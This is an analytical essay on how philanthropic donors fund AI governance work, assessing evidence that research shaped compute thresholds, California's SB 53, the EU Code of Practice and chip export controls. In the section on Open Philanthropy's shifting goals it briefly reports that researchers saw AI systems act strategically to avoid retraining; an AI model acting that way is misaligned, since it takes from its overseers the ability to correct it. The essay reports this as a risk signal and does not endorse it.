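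The complaint about links to the industry persists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published in mid-2026, mentions it in connection with both Horizon and TechCongress. But people with other politics now run programmes too. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. GovAI planned an online course for congressional and executive staff for the autumn of 2026. Participants in both already work in government, so the test is whether they do their jobs better afterwards, and there is no need to estimate whether they would have entered government anyway.

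Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Transformer interviewed, generally likes privately funded fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. Congress once employed its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when lawmakers closed it in the 1990s. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a replacement would cost closer to $100 million a year today. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs permanent experts and that fellowships are too small to fill the gap. Until Congress pays for more experts of its own, the alternative to a donor-funded fellow may often be a briefing from a company. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of it was on AI.

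### When fellows go to AI companies

Some fellows go to work for the companies that governments are trying to regulate. GovAI plainly counts such moves as successes, and says its 2025 fellows have gone on to influential roles at places including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and several think tanks. One of its year-long research scholars left for Microsoft.

The case for placing people in companies is reasonable. Companies decide when to release a model and what their safety frameworks require, and few outsiders know enough about these decisions to influence them. Someone who understands the risks and works on a safety framework may prevent more harm than a third adviser in a ministry. Some may also bring what they learn to a government later, as Blumenthal's fellow did.

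The case against donors paying to train people for companies is that governments need these people more, since they are short of experts and can't match company salaries. Companies can also afford to train their own staff. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that now covers economics and policy as well as technical research, and pays £2,310 a week in Britain, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. That is more than twice GovAI's summer stipend, which works out at about £1,000 a week.

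A wealthy AI company would probably have filled the post with someone competent anyway, so a fellow who takes it adds less than one would expect from the job title. People who think the companies are moving too fast would consider some of these hires harmful, because a capable policy team can help a company win over regulators and resist new laws.

The value of a placement depends heavily on the job. A fellow who checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework does very different work from one who lobbies against a licensing bill, but both could appear in GovAI's figures as working in AI governance. If a quarter of a programme's additional people go to companies and a donor thinks those jobs do no good, the cost per useful person rises by a third. Donors could make this calculation themselves if GovAI published how many of its alumni work for governments, think tanks and companies,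 and in what kind of role.

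## What the research has changed in law and company policy

Papers, advisers and well-placed alumni lower a risk only if they change someone's decision. Such influence is hard to establish, because a law can closely resemble a research paper that had no effect on it. The officials may have had the idea first, or they and the researchers may both have taken it from someone else.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. Research published after a decision can't have caused it, though earlier research may still have made no difference. Citations show that somebody knew the paper, but officials also cite papers to defend choices they have already made, and laws rarely cite anything. An account from the person who made the decision, such as Senator Nunn's description of the briefing he received in 1991, is better evidence. A researcher who later joins the office that writes the rule can bring the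 ideas into it, although the office may have hired someone who already agreed with it. The most valuable and rarest evidence is a credible account of what would have happened without the research.

In this section, evidence that research influenced a decision is strong if the people who made the decision confirm the influence and no other explanation fits as well. It is moderate if there is a clear route from the research to the decision but much the same thing might have happened anyway. It is weak if there is little beyond a resemblance between the two.

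### Compute thresholds

Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. This lets regulators identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone has tested them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early case for regulating frontier AI models. Its 24 authors worked at GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report their models, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. In an appendix they gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, but made no definite recommendation. They estimated that this much computation would cost roughly $100 million or more. Based on figures in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), it would take about 41,000 Nvidia A100 chips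 running at full speed for three months.

The paper came out in July 2023. On 19 September, RAND's Jeff Alstott suggested the same number to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). On 30 October, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

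The timing is consistent with the research having influenced the order, but the choice of 10^26 is weak evidence that it did. Alstott described 10^26 as several times larger than any previous AI system, so anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models and exempt existing ones might have picked it. The decision to measure training compute at all is better evidence, because Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that had suggested it. GovAI points out that witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in both houses of Congress. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio did so in the Senate in July 2023, early enough to affect the order, but the House testimony came in December, after it was issued. Overall, there is moderate evidence that the field influenced the order, but only weak evidence that this paper did.

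The case that research influenced the law is weaker still for the European Union, whose AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds appeared the following May, so it can't have inspired either this number or the US threshold of 10^26. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounts to only around 20 months of growth.

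### RAND and the 2023 order

RAND's part in the order led to a political dispute. In December 2023 Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and some colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which contained the reporting rules.

The following September, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz accused RAND of having an outsized role in the order, which he said included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on advanced AI, and that Matheny had ties to Anthropic through the trust that helps oversee it. He argued that the order protected established AI companies from competition, and he linked it to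 what he called the administration's censorship of social media.

RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later added that Matheny had no role in writing the order and that RAND's researchers had given technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request.

Cruz and RAND agree that RAND's staff helped to shape the order. This is probably true, because Cruz had reason to exaggerate RAND's role and RAND had reason to play it down. Their agreement is strong evidence of involvement, much stronger than a matching number.

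Cruz's claim about the six recommendations is only partly right. The order dealt with similar subjects, but Alstott had asked for more. He wanted an independent assessment of the most powerful models and the option to hold back any that were not safe enough. The order instead made companies share their safety test results and report how they protected their models from theft. The order would probably have been stricter if RAND had controlled the text.

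Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend $10.5 million of what it gave RAND, and he divided it among training, a graduate school, research on China and a fund for research useful to policymakers. That discretion makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy dictated particular clauses. Critics can still object more broadly that donors who pay for policy advice gain influence that other citizens lack.

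It is less clear how the order would have differed without RAND. The White House was already planning to act and had asked for help, and Alstott had recently worked there. Other experts could have supplied a threshold. RAND may mainly have made the order more precise, and perhaps quicker to write.

### What became of the thresholds

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. By then other governments had started using compute thresholds, and American states have since written the same number into law.

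| Measure | What brings a model under it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
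| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | As signed, 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Classified tests of hacking ability | In force, but voluntary for companies |

New York's governor and legislative leaders used California's law as their framework, according to *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the act before some agreed amendments. A researcher who influenced the federal order may therefore have had a lasting effect through states that copied from it and from one another. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with such a law.

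Compute thresholds are becoming less useful, partly because the number of models above them is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by a GovAI fellow, estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. A threshold meant for a handful of unusual models would then cover many ordinary ones.

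The other reason is that developers have made reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, a much bigger part of training. Before this change, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They knew that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but thought that measuring the extra compute was impractical.

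Heim and Koessler's approach would have regulators count only the operations used in pre-training. California counts later training too, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU probably does as well, while Biden's order left the matter unclear, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. Lawmakers did better by not taking the researchers' advice on this. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is just over California's threshold, but a count of pre-training alone would leave the model out. Even California's rule misses improvements that come from letting a model work longer on each answer, because this adds nothing to its training total.

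Regulators also depend on companies to report their own figures, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies as a weakness in both the American and European rules. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that these rules measure what goes into a model when they should look at what it does in use. Heim and Koessler had partly answered this by proposing that regulators use the threshold only as a first filter and then choose precautions based on tests of the model itself.

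The current federal order, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), no longer uses compute to filter which models it covers. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It directs three agencies to design classified tests of how well models can hack, and to use those tests to decide which models the order covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Participation is voluntary for companies, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly rules out any power to license models. Researchers had argued for years that capability tests track danger better than compute does, but no public evidence shows that their papers led to this choice.

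### Safety frameworks, from promise to law

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon until it has added specific safeguards. Anthropic published the first prominent framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed.

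Berger and Oehlsen credit this "if-then" structure to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, a British government department, the Carnegie Endowment and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They include it in a list of policy work they find valuable and say that Open Philanthropy funded some of the items, without specifying which. *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed something similar two months before Anthropic's framework, arguing that risk assessments should determine whether and how a company releases a model. People at the companies co-wrote that paper, so it is hard to separate what outside researchers contributed from what the companies would have worked out themselves.

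California wrote frameworks into law after an earlier bill failed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, be able to shut them down promptly and pay for an outside audit every year. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Newsom himself said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

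Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". In September 2025 he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said the bill put the group's advice into practice by requiring companies to disclose what they do without prescribing how they do it. The evidence for the group's influence is fairly strong, because the governor asked for the advice, received it before the bill passed and signed a law that fits it. The evidence that any donor-funded centre changed the law is moderate at best. Berger and Oehlsen's list also includes proposals such as SB 53, but that doesn't show Open Philanthropy paid for any of the work behind them.

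The new law is much weaker than the one Newsom vetoed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The new law also omits the audits. The threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had complained about laws that apply only to the largest models.

According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the remaining rules require developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it annually. Every developer above the threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The large developers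 face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue.

California has since gone further. Moses describes one new law that creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and another that will require auditors to register from 2029, though neither requires companies to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to study mandatory checks by outsiders, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Lawmakers would still have to pass them. If they do, much of what SB 1047 proposed could become law.

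The federal government could also undo some of this. An order Trump signed in December 2025 discourages states from regulating AI, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws.

In 2025 GovAI's researchers also gave companies feedback on drafts of their frameworks and advised officials who wanted to understand the frameworks. GovAI doesn't identify any wording that a company changed as a result. Confidentiality may prevent it from doing so, but without an example or a statement from a company, the evidence that GovAI influenced the frameworks is weak.

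### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, so the Code of Practice provides it. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, first-named author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code.

There is strong evidence that Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, influenced the Code, because he was officially one of the people who wrote it. The evidence on how much difference he made is weak. Close to 1,000 people and organisations took part, the Act had already settled the main duties, and the European Commission had to approve the result. If Anderljung had declined, the Commission would have appointed another expert, quite possibly one with similar views, so his contribution is the difference between the Code as it stands and the one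 his replacement would have helped to write.

Donors could find out more for fairly little money. The drafters published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, so someone could trace when each important provision first appeared, look for it in earlier research, and ask the other chairs which people had argued for it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act binds all of them whether or not they signed. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

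### Chips and export controls

CSET, the Georgetown centre set up with Open Philanthropy's money, is the clearest example of people carrying ideas into government. In 2020 its researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, partly by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

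Matheny was CSET's founding director before he went to RAND. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). There he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, using a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip restrictions. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funding between 2019 and 2021, giving it $97 million, well above its original commitment of $55 million.

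Critics see a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner accepts that such ties don't prove a donor dictated anything, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Moskovitz has since moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

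The research came before the policy and recommended much of what the government did, and former colleagues of the researchers held relevant government posts. But the United States was already moving toward such controls. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China the most advanced chip-making machines. Without CSET, the government would probably still have imposed controls, though perhaps later or less well targeted. There is fairly strong evidence that CSET shaped the details of the policy and moderate evidence that it caused the policy.

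The policy has since loosened. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule, issued in Biden's last days in office, that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It kept the restrictions on China, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than it could before.

### What organisations claim for themselves

Most claims of influence come from the organisations that want credit for it, so they need checking. For example, in a review of its work in 2024, Convergence Analysis, a nine-person think tank, said that its advice to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, directly informed a proposed rule on reporting by AI developers. It also said that the EU's Code of Practice had incorporated its recommendations and some of its wording.

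The dates make both claims less impressive. Convergence credits its report on AI model registries, but that report came out in October 2024, after the bureau had published the proposed rule in September. Convergence may have advised officials before its report was ready. Elsewhere, though, the review says only that Convergence "consulted on" the proposed rule, which could mean that it sent comments after the rule was published. The rule was also based on Biden's order, which Trump had revoked two months before the review appeared in March 2025. The Code was still a draft then, so Convergence couldn't know whether its wording would survive.

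Convergence may still have had some influence. It also admits that a House committee set aside a joint proposal that came out of its work on tracking AI chips. But it was asking for $440,000 to stay open until the end of 2025, which gave it good reason to describe its year favourably.

GovAI is usually more careful, though its wording can still overstate its influence. Its review of 2023 says the US government was "now" exploring a measure proposed in one paper, which would have cloud companies check who their customers are. But the review links to a presidential order from January 2021, two years before the paper. The Oxford Martin School says that affiliates of its AI governance initiative hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which suggests a route for influence but doesn't identify a decision that was influenced.

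A donor who adds such claims together will also count some achievements more than once. If GovAI, Convergence and Oxford each take credit for the same clause of the Code, the donor may think that three grants produced three improvements. A more useful review would show the clause's wording before and after the organisation's advice, and name an official who could confirm what happened. Funders who interview officials about a decision should also interview those who rejected the advice.

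### From a changed rule to a lower risk

A law influenced by research makes people safer only if it changes how a company behaves and that change makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Even perfect documentation of the research's influence on the law would not establish either.

Suppose SB 53 covers six large developers, and five of them had already published safety frameworks. The law might then produce one new framework and make the other five harder to abandon. If the sixth company writes a vague document and changes nothing else, most of the benefit depends on whether one of the others would otherwise have weakened its promises. That benefit could be large, but nobody can observe it directly. Some laws might also make AI development more dangerous, so having influenced a law can count against a grant.

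The people closest to these laws are cautious about what the laws have achieved. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, still treated important choices as open. Moses argues that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important incidents, which would make a law based on disclosure much less useful. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) calls the effectiveness of existing measures uncertain. It surveyed 24 experts to find the most promising measures, which is a reasonable way to choose between policies but can't show that any of them has worked.

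Better evidence would be a case where a company delayed a release because its framework required it to, or where an incident report led other developers to fix the same fault. California may soon provide some, because from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report. The summaries will leave out company names, and a low count could mean that few incidents occurred or that companies reported few of them.

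## Which policy goals donors are willing to back

If even a well-enforced law can raise the risk it was meant to lower, donors have to decide which laws are worth supporting. An intermediate goal is something a donor pursues, such as a licensing law or better security at AI companies, because it should make a later catastrophe less likely. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was willing to back very few such goals. By 2025 it was naming bills it valued, and other donors wanted to go much further and restrict AI development itself.

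### When success could do harm

Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, explained in the 2020 essay on its early grants why so few goals looked safe to fund. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI companies there more careful, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress is just as hard to judge. The resulting economic growth could make politics less zero-sum, but people would have less time to work out how to control the technology.

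Muehlhauser calls this sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm overall. It differs from the ordinary risk that a grant achieves nothing and the money is wasted. A campaign for a licensing law, for example, would make the world worse if it succeeded and the law drove development into secret programmes. Sign uncertainty is also a more practical problem than philosophical cluelessness about the next thousand years, since a donor can be unsure of the sign over the next ten.

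A footnote to the essay shows how much this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose another $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

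0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. This grant is twice as likely to do good as to do harm, and it is still only half as good as the first one. A funder with better uses for its money may reasonably turn it down.

The table extends the example to other chances of harm.

| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value | Cost per unit |
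|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 | $33,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | No benefit at any price |

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the harm were 200 units instead of 100, a 20% chance of it would be enough to reduce the expected value to zero.

On these numbers, a funder might also have reason to pay for research first. If a study could identify in advance every case in which the second grant would do harm, the funder would keep its money in those cases, and the expected value would rise from 20 units to 40. A study that caught only half of them would add 10 units per grant. If it guided twenty such grants, it would add 200 units, which would otherwise cost $10 million.

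Research may not be able to show whether a policy would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser and several others had worked on this question for years, but in 2021 he wasn't sure they understood it much better than when they started. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

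### What Open Philanthropy funded instead

The essay lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and none of the entries names a law or a bill. Muehlhauser guesses that 22 of the grants went almost entirely to governance work and that governance accounted for less than 35% of each of 11 others. The recipients include Dafoe's groups at Yale and Oxford, CSET, several Washington think tanks, scholarship holders and 80,000 Hours.

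Most of the money therefore paid for people to study which goals were worth pursuing, train others or advise governments. For example, the Wilson Center ran AI seminars for congressional staff, which Muehlhauser counted among the work that had probably helped. He thought each of these efforts had improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and that for most of them there was still some doubt about whether they had done more good than harm.

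Open Philanthropy's support for work on assurance was one of a few exceptions. Assurance means finding ways to become confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended, and Open Philanthropy paid for reports on how difficult this is. Such work probably looked safer than a licensing law because better tests are unlikely to push a company abroad, though they could do harm by giving people false confidence.

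Uncertainty about whether particular laws would help or harm may not be the only reason donors gave so little to support them. American tax rules limit how much lobbying charitable donations can pay for, although they allow a research paper to recommend a policy if it presents the facts fully and fairly. There were also few serious bills on catastrophic AI risk to support in 2020.

### Asking the field

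Open Philanthropy also commissioned a survey of which goals people in the field would support. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote in October and November 2022 to 229 people it believed knew a lot about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 goals, and which others they would add. It also asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, when they expected transformative AI, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning their overall plan for how humanity could get through its arrival safely.

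The public announcement doesn't report where respondents agreed or disagreed. The results are in a separate summary with its own rules on sharing. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who announced the survey under these usernames, at first gave access only on request, then in July 2023 opened the folder to anyone with the link. This caution may have been sensible, but it made the survey less useful than it could have been for settling the argument in public.

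*New Survey*, a GovAI study from the following year with public results, does show agreement on narrower questions. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies developing artificial general intelligence should do. The experts overwhelmingly supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and restrictions on how people use a model. But agreeing that a company should test its models is much easier than agreeing on whether a government should license them, because the company's tests have fewer side effects on other countries.

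Rethink Priorities finished collecting answers for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* just as ChatGPT came out, at the end of November 2022. One of the organisers commented that this and later events had "majorly changed the landscape", partly by giving researchers openings to influence policy, and that newer readers might notice odd omissions. Since then, the EU and California have passed laws on advanced AI. The survey's list of 53 goals is probably still a useful catalogue, but the answers are a poor guide to what a donor should fund in late 2026, because many respondents would judge a goal differently now that they can see a real bill and who opposes it.

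Even a new survey would have limits. Rethink Priorities chose people from a small field who already knew one another's arguments, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Studying how companies responded to earlier laws would be a better way to learn whether a licensing law would drive developers abroad.

A newer approach is to ask which goals look good under many plans. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine plans for reaching a world with powerful AI safely. The plans differ in how involved governments are, how many projects build the most advanced systems, and how rival countries relate to each other. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine, since few plans work if anyone can steal the most dangerous models. Widening America's lead over China is valuable under some plans but looks less valuable under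 those that try to preserve a balance of power.

This shows why donors are unsure whether a policy goal would do good or harm, though it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Two donors who disagree about America's lead can discuss how they expect AI to change the balance of power, instead of arguing about the goal itself.

### A list of laws, then an approach

In April 2023, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023) set out policies that Muehlhauser thought would probably reduce existential risk. For hardware, he wanted security features on advanced chips, a system for tracking the chips, licences for anyone assembling a large cluster, and a way to shut clusters down quickly. For the most capable models, he wanted licensing, export controls, strict security, and testing, some of it by an independent auditor. He also favoured incident reporting, clearer liability, an antitrust exemption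 so that companies could cooperate on safety, and public funding for certain kinds of safety research and for defensive cybersecurity.

He stressed that these were his own opinions and not Open Philanthropy's. He was also on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. He warned that any of the policies might do more harm than good, and said that as far as he knew, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately. Because of the earlier caution, the field had few finished proposals when politicians became interested in AI, though it did have people who could advise them.

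He left out American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. He had weakly favoured them in 2022, but a year later he weakly opposed them because newer analysis suggested they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. On his later view, a donor who campaigned for those subsidies in 2022 would probably have been increasing the risk.

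In their 2025 account of Open Philanthropy's strategy, Berger and Oehlsen quoted the doubts from the 2020 essay and said substantial uncertainty remained, but they could now describe three broad aims. Visibility means knowing what the most advanced AI can do, through tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts and good journalism. Safeguards are technical methods and policies to prevent the worst outcomes. Capacity means having enough skilled people and strong institutions to respond, which was already the purpose of many early grants.

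The safeguards that Berger and Oehlsen find valuable include laws such as SB 53 and a proposed bipartisan federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Naming particular bills was a change from 2020, when Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals because its expectations about their effects were still changing so much. However, finding a bill valuable does not necessarily mean funding work on it.

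In the meantime, the heads of the leading AI companies had said publicly that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority. Researchers had seen AI systems behave strategically to avoid retraining, and in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said that their models were getting close to being able to help design biological weapons. These developments make it more likely that there is a serious risk to reduce, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a given law would reduce it.

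The content of SB 53 may be a better explanation. Its disclosure rules cost a large developer little and give it hardly any reason to move abroad. Strict licensing might prevent more harm but could also backfire more badly. A funder that worries about whether a policy will do more good than harm should find a disclosure law easier to support, even if it expects the law to achieve less.

Open Philanthropy's support for regulation was also selective. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often found proposed rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and that they were usually sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. Putting the worst risks first follows from the donors' aims, though someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring algorithm might reasonably object. A funder that wants support from both parties also has a practical reason not to back every bill.

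They also consider it very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, but this commitment looks less robust. Delaney and colleagues show that it is among the goals whose value depends most on which plan is right. If a close race makes both sides careless, helping one side stay ahead could make that side safer by giving it time to spare, or could make the other side rush.

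### Less time to find out

The next change was in expectations about the speed of AI progress. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger admits that he was initially sceptical about the importance of work on AI risk, and that for several years he half expected progress to slow. By March 2026 he expected fast progress to continue by default. People who had predicted that artificial general intelligence would come soon had been much more accurate than he had.

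Coefficient's leaders have paid more attention to the possibility that little time is left before transformative AI arrives. Claire Zabel, a staff member, is building a team to prepare for this and choosing projects that could help. Coefficient has also shortened its approval process for some technical safety grants, and other teams were considering similar changes. In May 2026 it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, in which Rosenfeld, the deputy director responsible for its AI and biosecurity funds, explains to family and friends why he thinks AI could transform the world within years and why the current course worries him.

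When timelines are short, waiting for research to resolve sign uncertainty can mean missing the chance to influence policy. The grant worth 20 units now would be worth 40 if a perfect study first revealed whether it would do harm. But if the study takes a year and there is a 50% chance that the legislature settles the question by then, waiting is worth half of 40, or 20 units, the same as acting at once. If the chance of missing the vote is higher, or the study is less than perfect, the funder does more good by acting now, although waiting saves money in the cases where the funder ends up giving nothing.

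This argument supports early action only if the funder already thinks the goal is more likely to help than to harm. A grant with equal chances of doing 100 units of good and 100 units of harm has an expected value of zero whenever it is made. Urgency can also mislead funders, because people who feel rushed tend to overrate whatever plan they have ready.

Berger said that, despite the urgency, Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because its staff could do more good in the long run by helping to start new organisations, which takes far more of their time per dollar. That makes sense if the important decisions come in 2028 or later, but if they come in 2027, some of those organisations will be too late to influence them.

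### Whether to slow AI down

Funders disagree most about whether to slow or stop AI development. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports restrictions more openly than any other major donor. His stated priorities include certified data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling rules, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund safe and useful AI, for example in healthcare.

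Keep the Future Human, an online essay by a different author, describes technical ways to implement some of these ideas. Under a speed limit, the hardware would stop a model from running faster than a set rate. A chip could also require a new licence after every small amount of computation, and the authorities could switch a model off by not sending the next licence.

The case for restrictions is that delaying advanced AI is easier to reverse than building it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, quoted by Convergence Analysis, argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without building general systems that surpass humans. If those systems later turn out to be safe, people can still build them, but once they exist there is probably no way back. On this view, a donor doesn't need to know exactly how dangerous the systems are, because launching them by mistake could lose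 everything, which is far worse than losing some years of benefits to an unnecessary delay.

This is a good argument that stopping AI is desirable, but it doesn't show that donors should fund the attempt. The attempt could fail halfway, leaving less careful countries ahead of more careful ones. Convergence Analysis thinks an indefinite halt would need unprecedented global coordination and tight control over computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, of whom more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035 and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. They considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, which CFR calls a dim prospect.

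Tallinn's own record shows how hard it is to judge whether funding will help or harm. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. According to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*, he was glad that the company would focus on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Muehlhauser.

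Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it spreads its funding across work that seems good in many possible futures. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it had no institutional view on AI.

An invented example shows the main advantage of splitting money between strategies. Suppose a funder has $100 million and two strategies, only one of which will work, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The benefit equals the square root of the millions spent on the right strategy. Funding only one gives a 50% chance of 10 units of benefit, or 5 on average, while splitting the money equally gives about 7 units whichever strategy is right. The largest funder in a small field has another reason to split its money, because people working on the strategies it didn't back might find nobody else to pay them.

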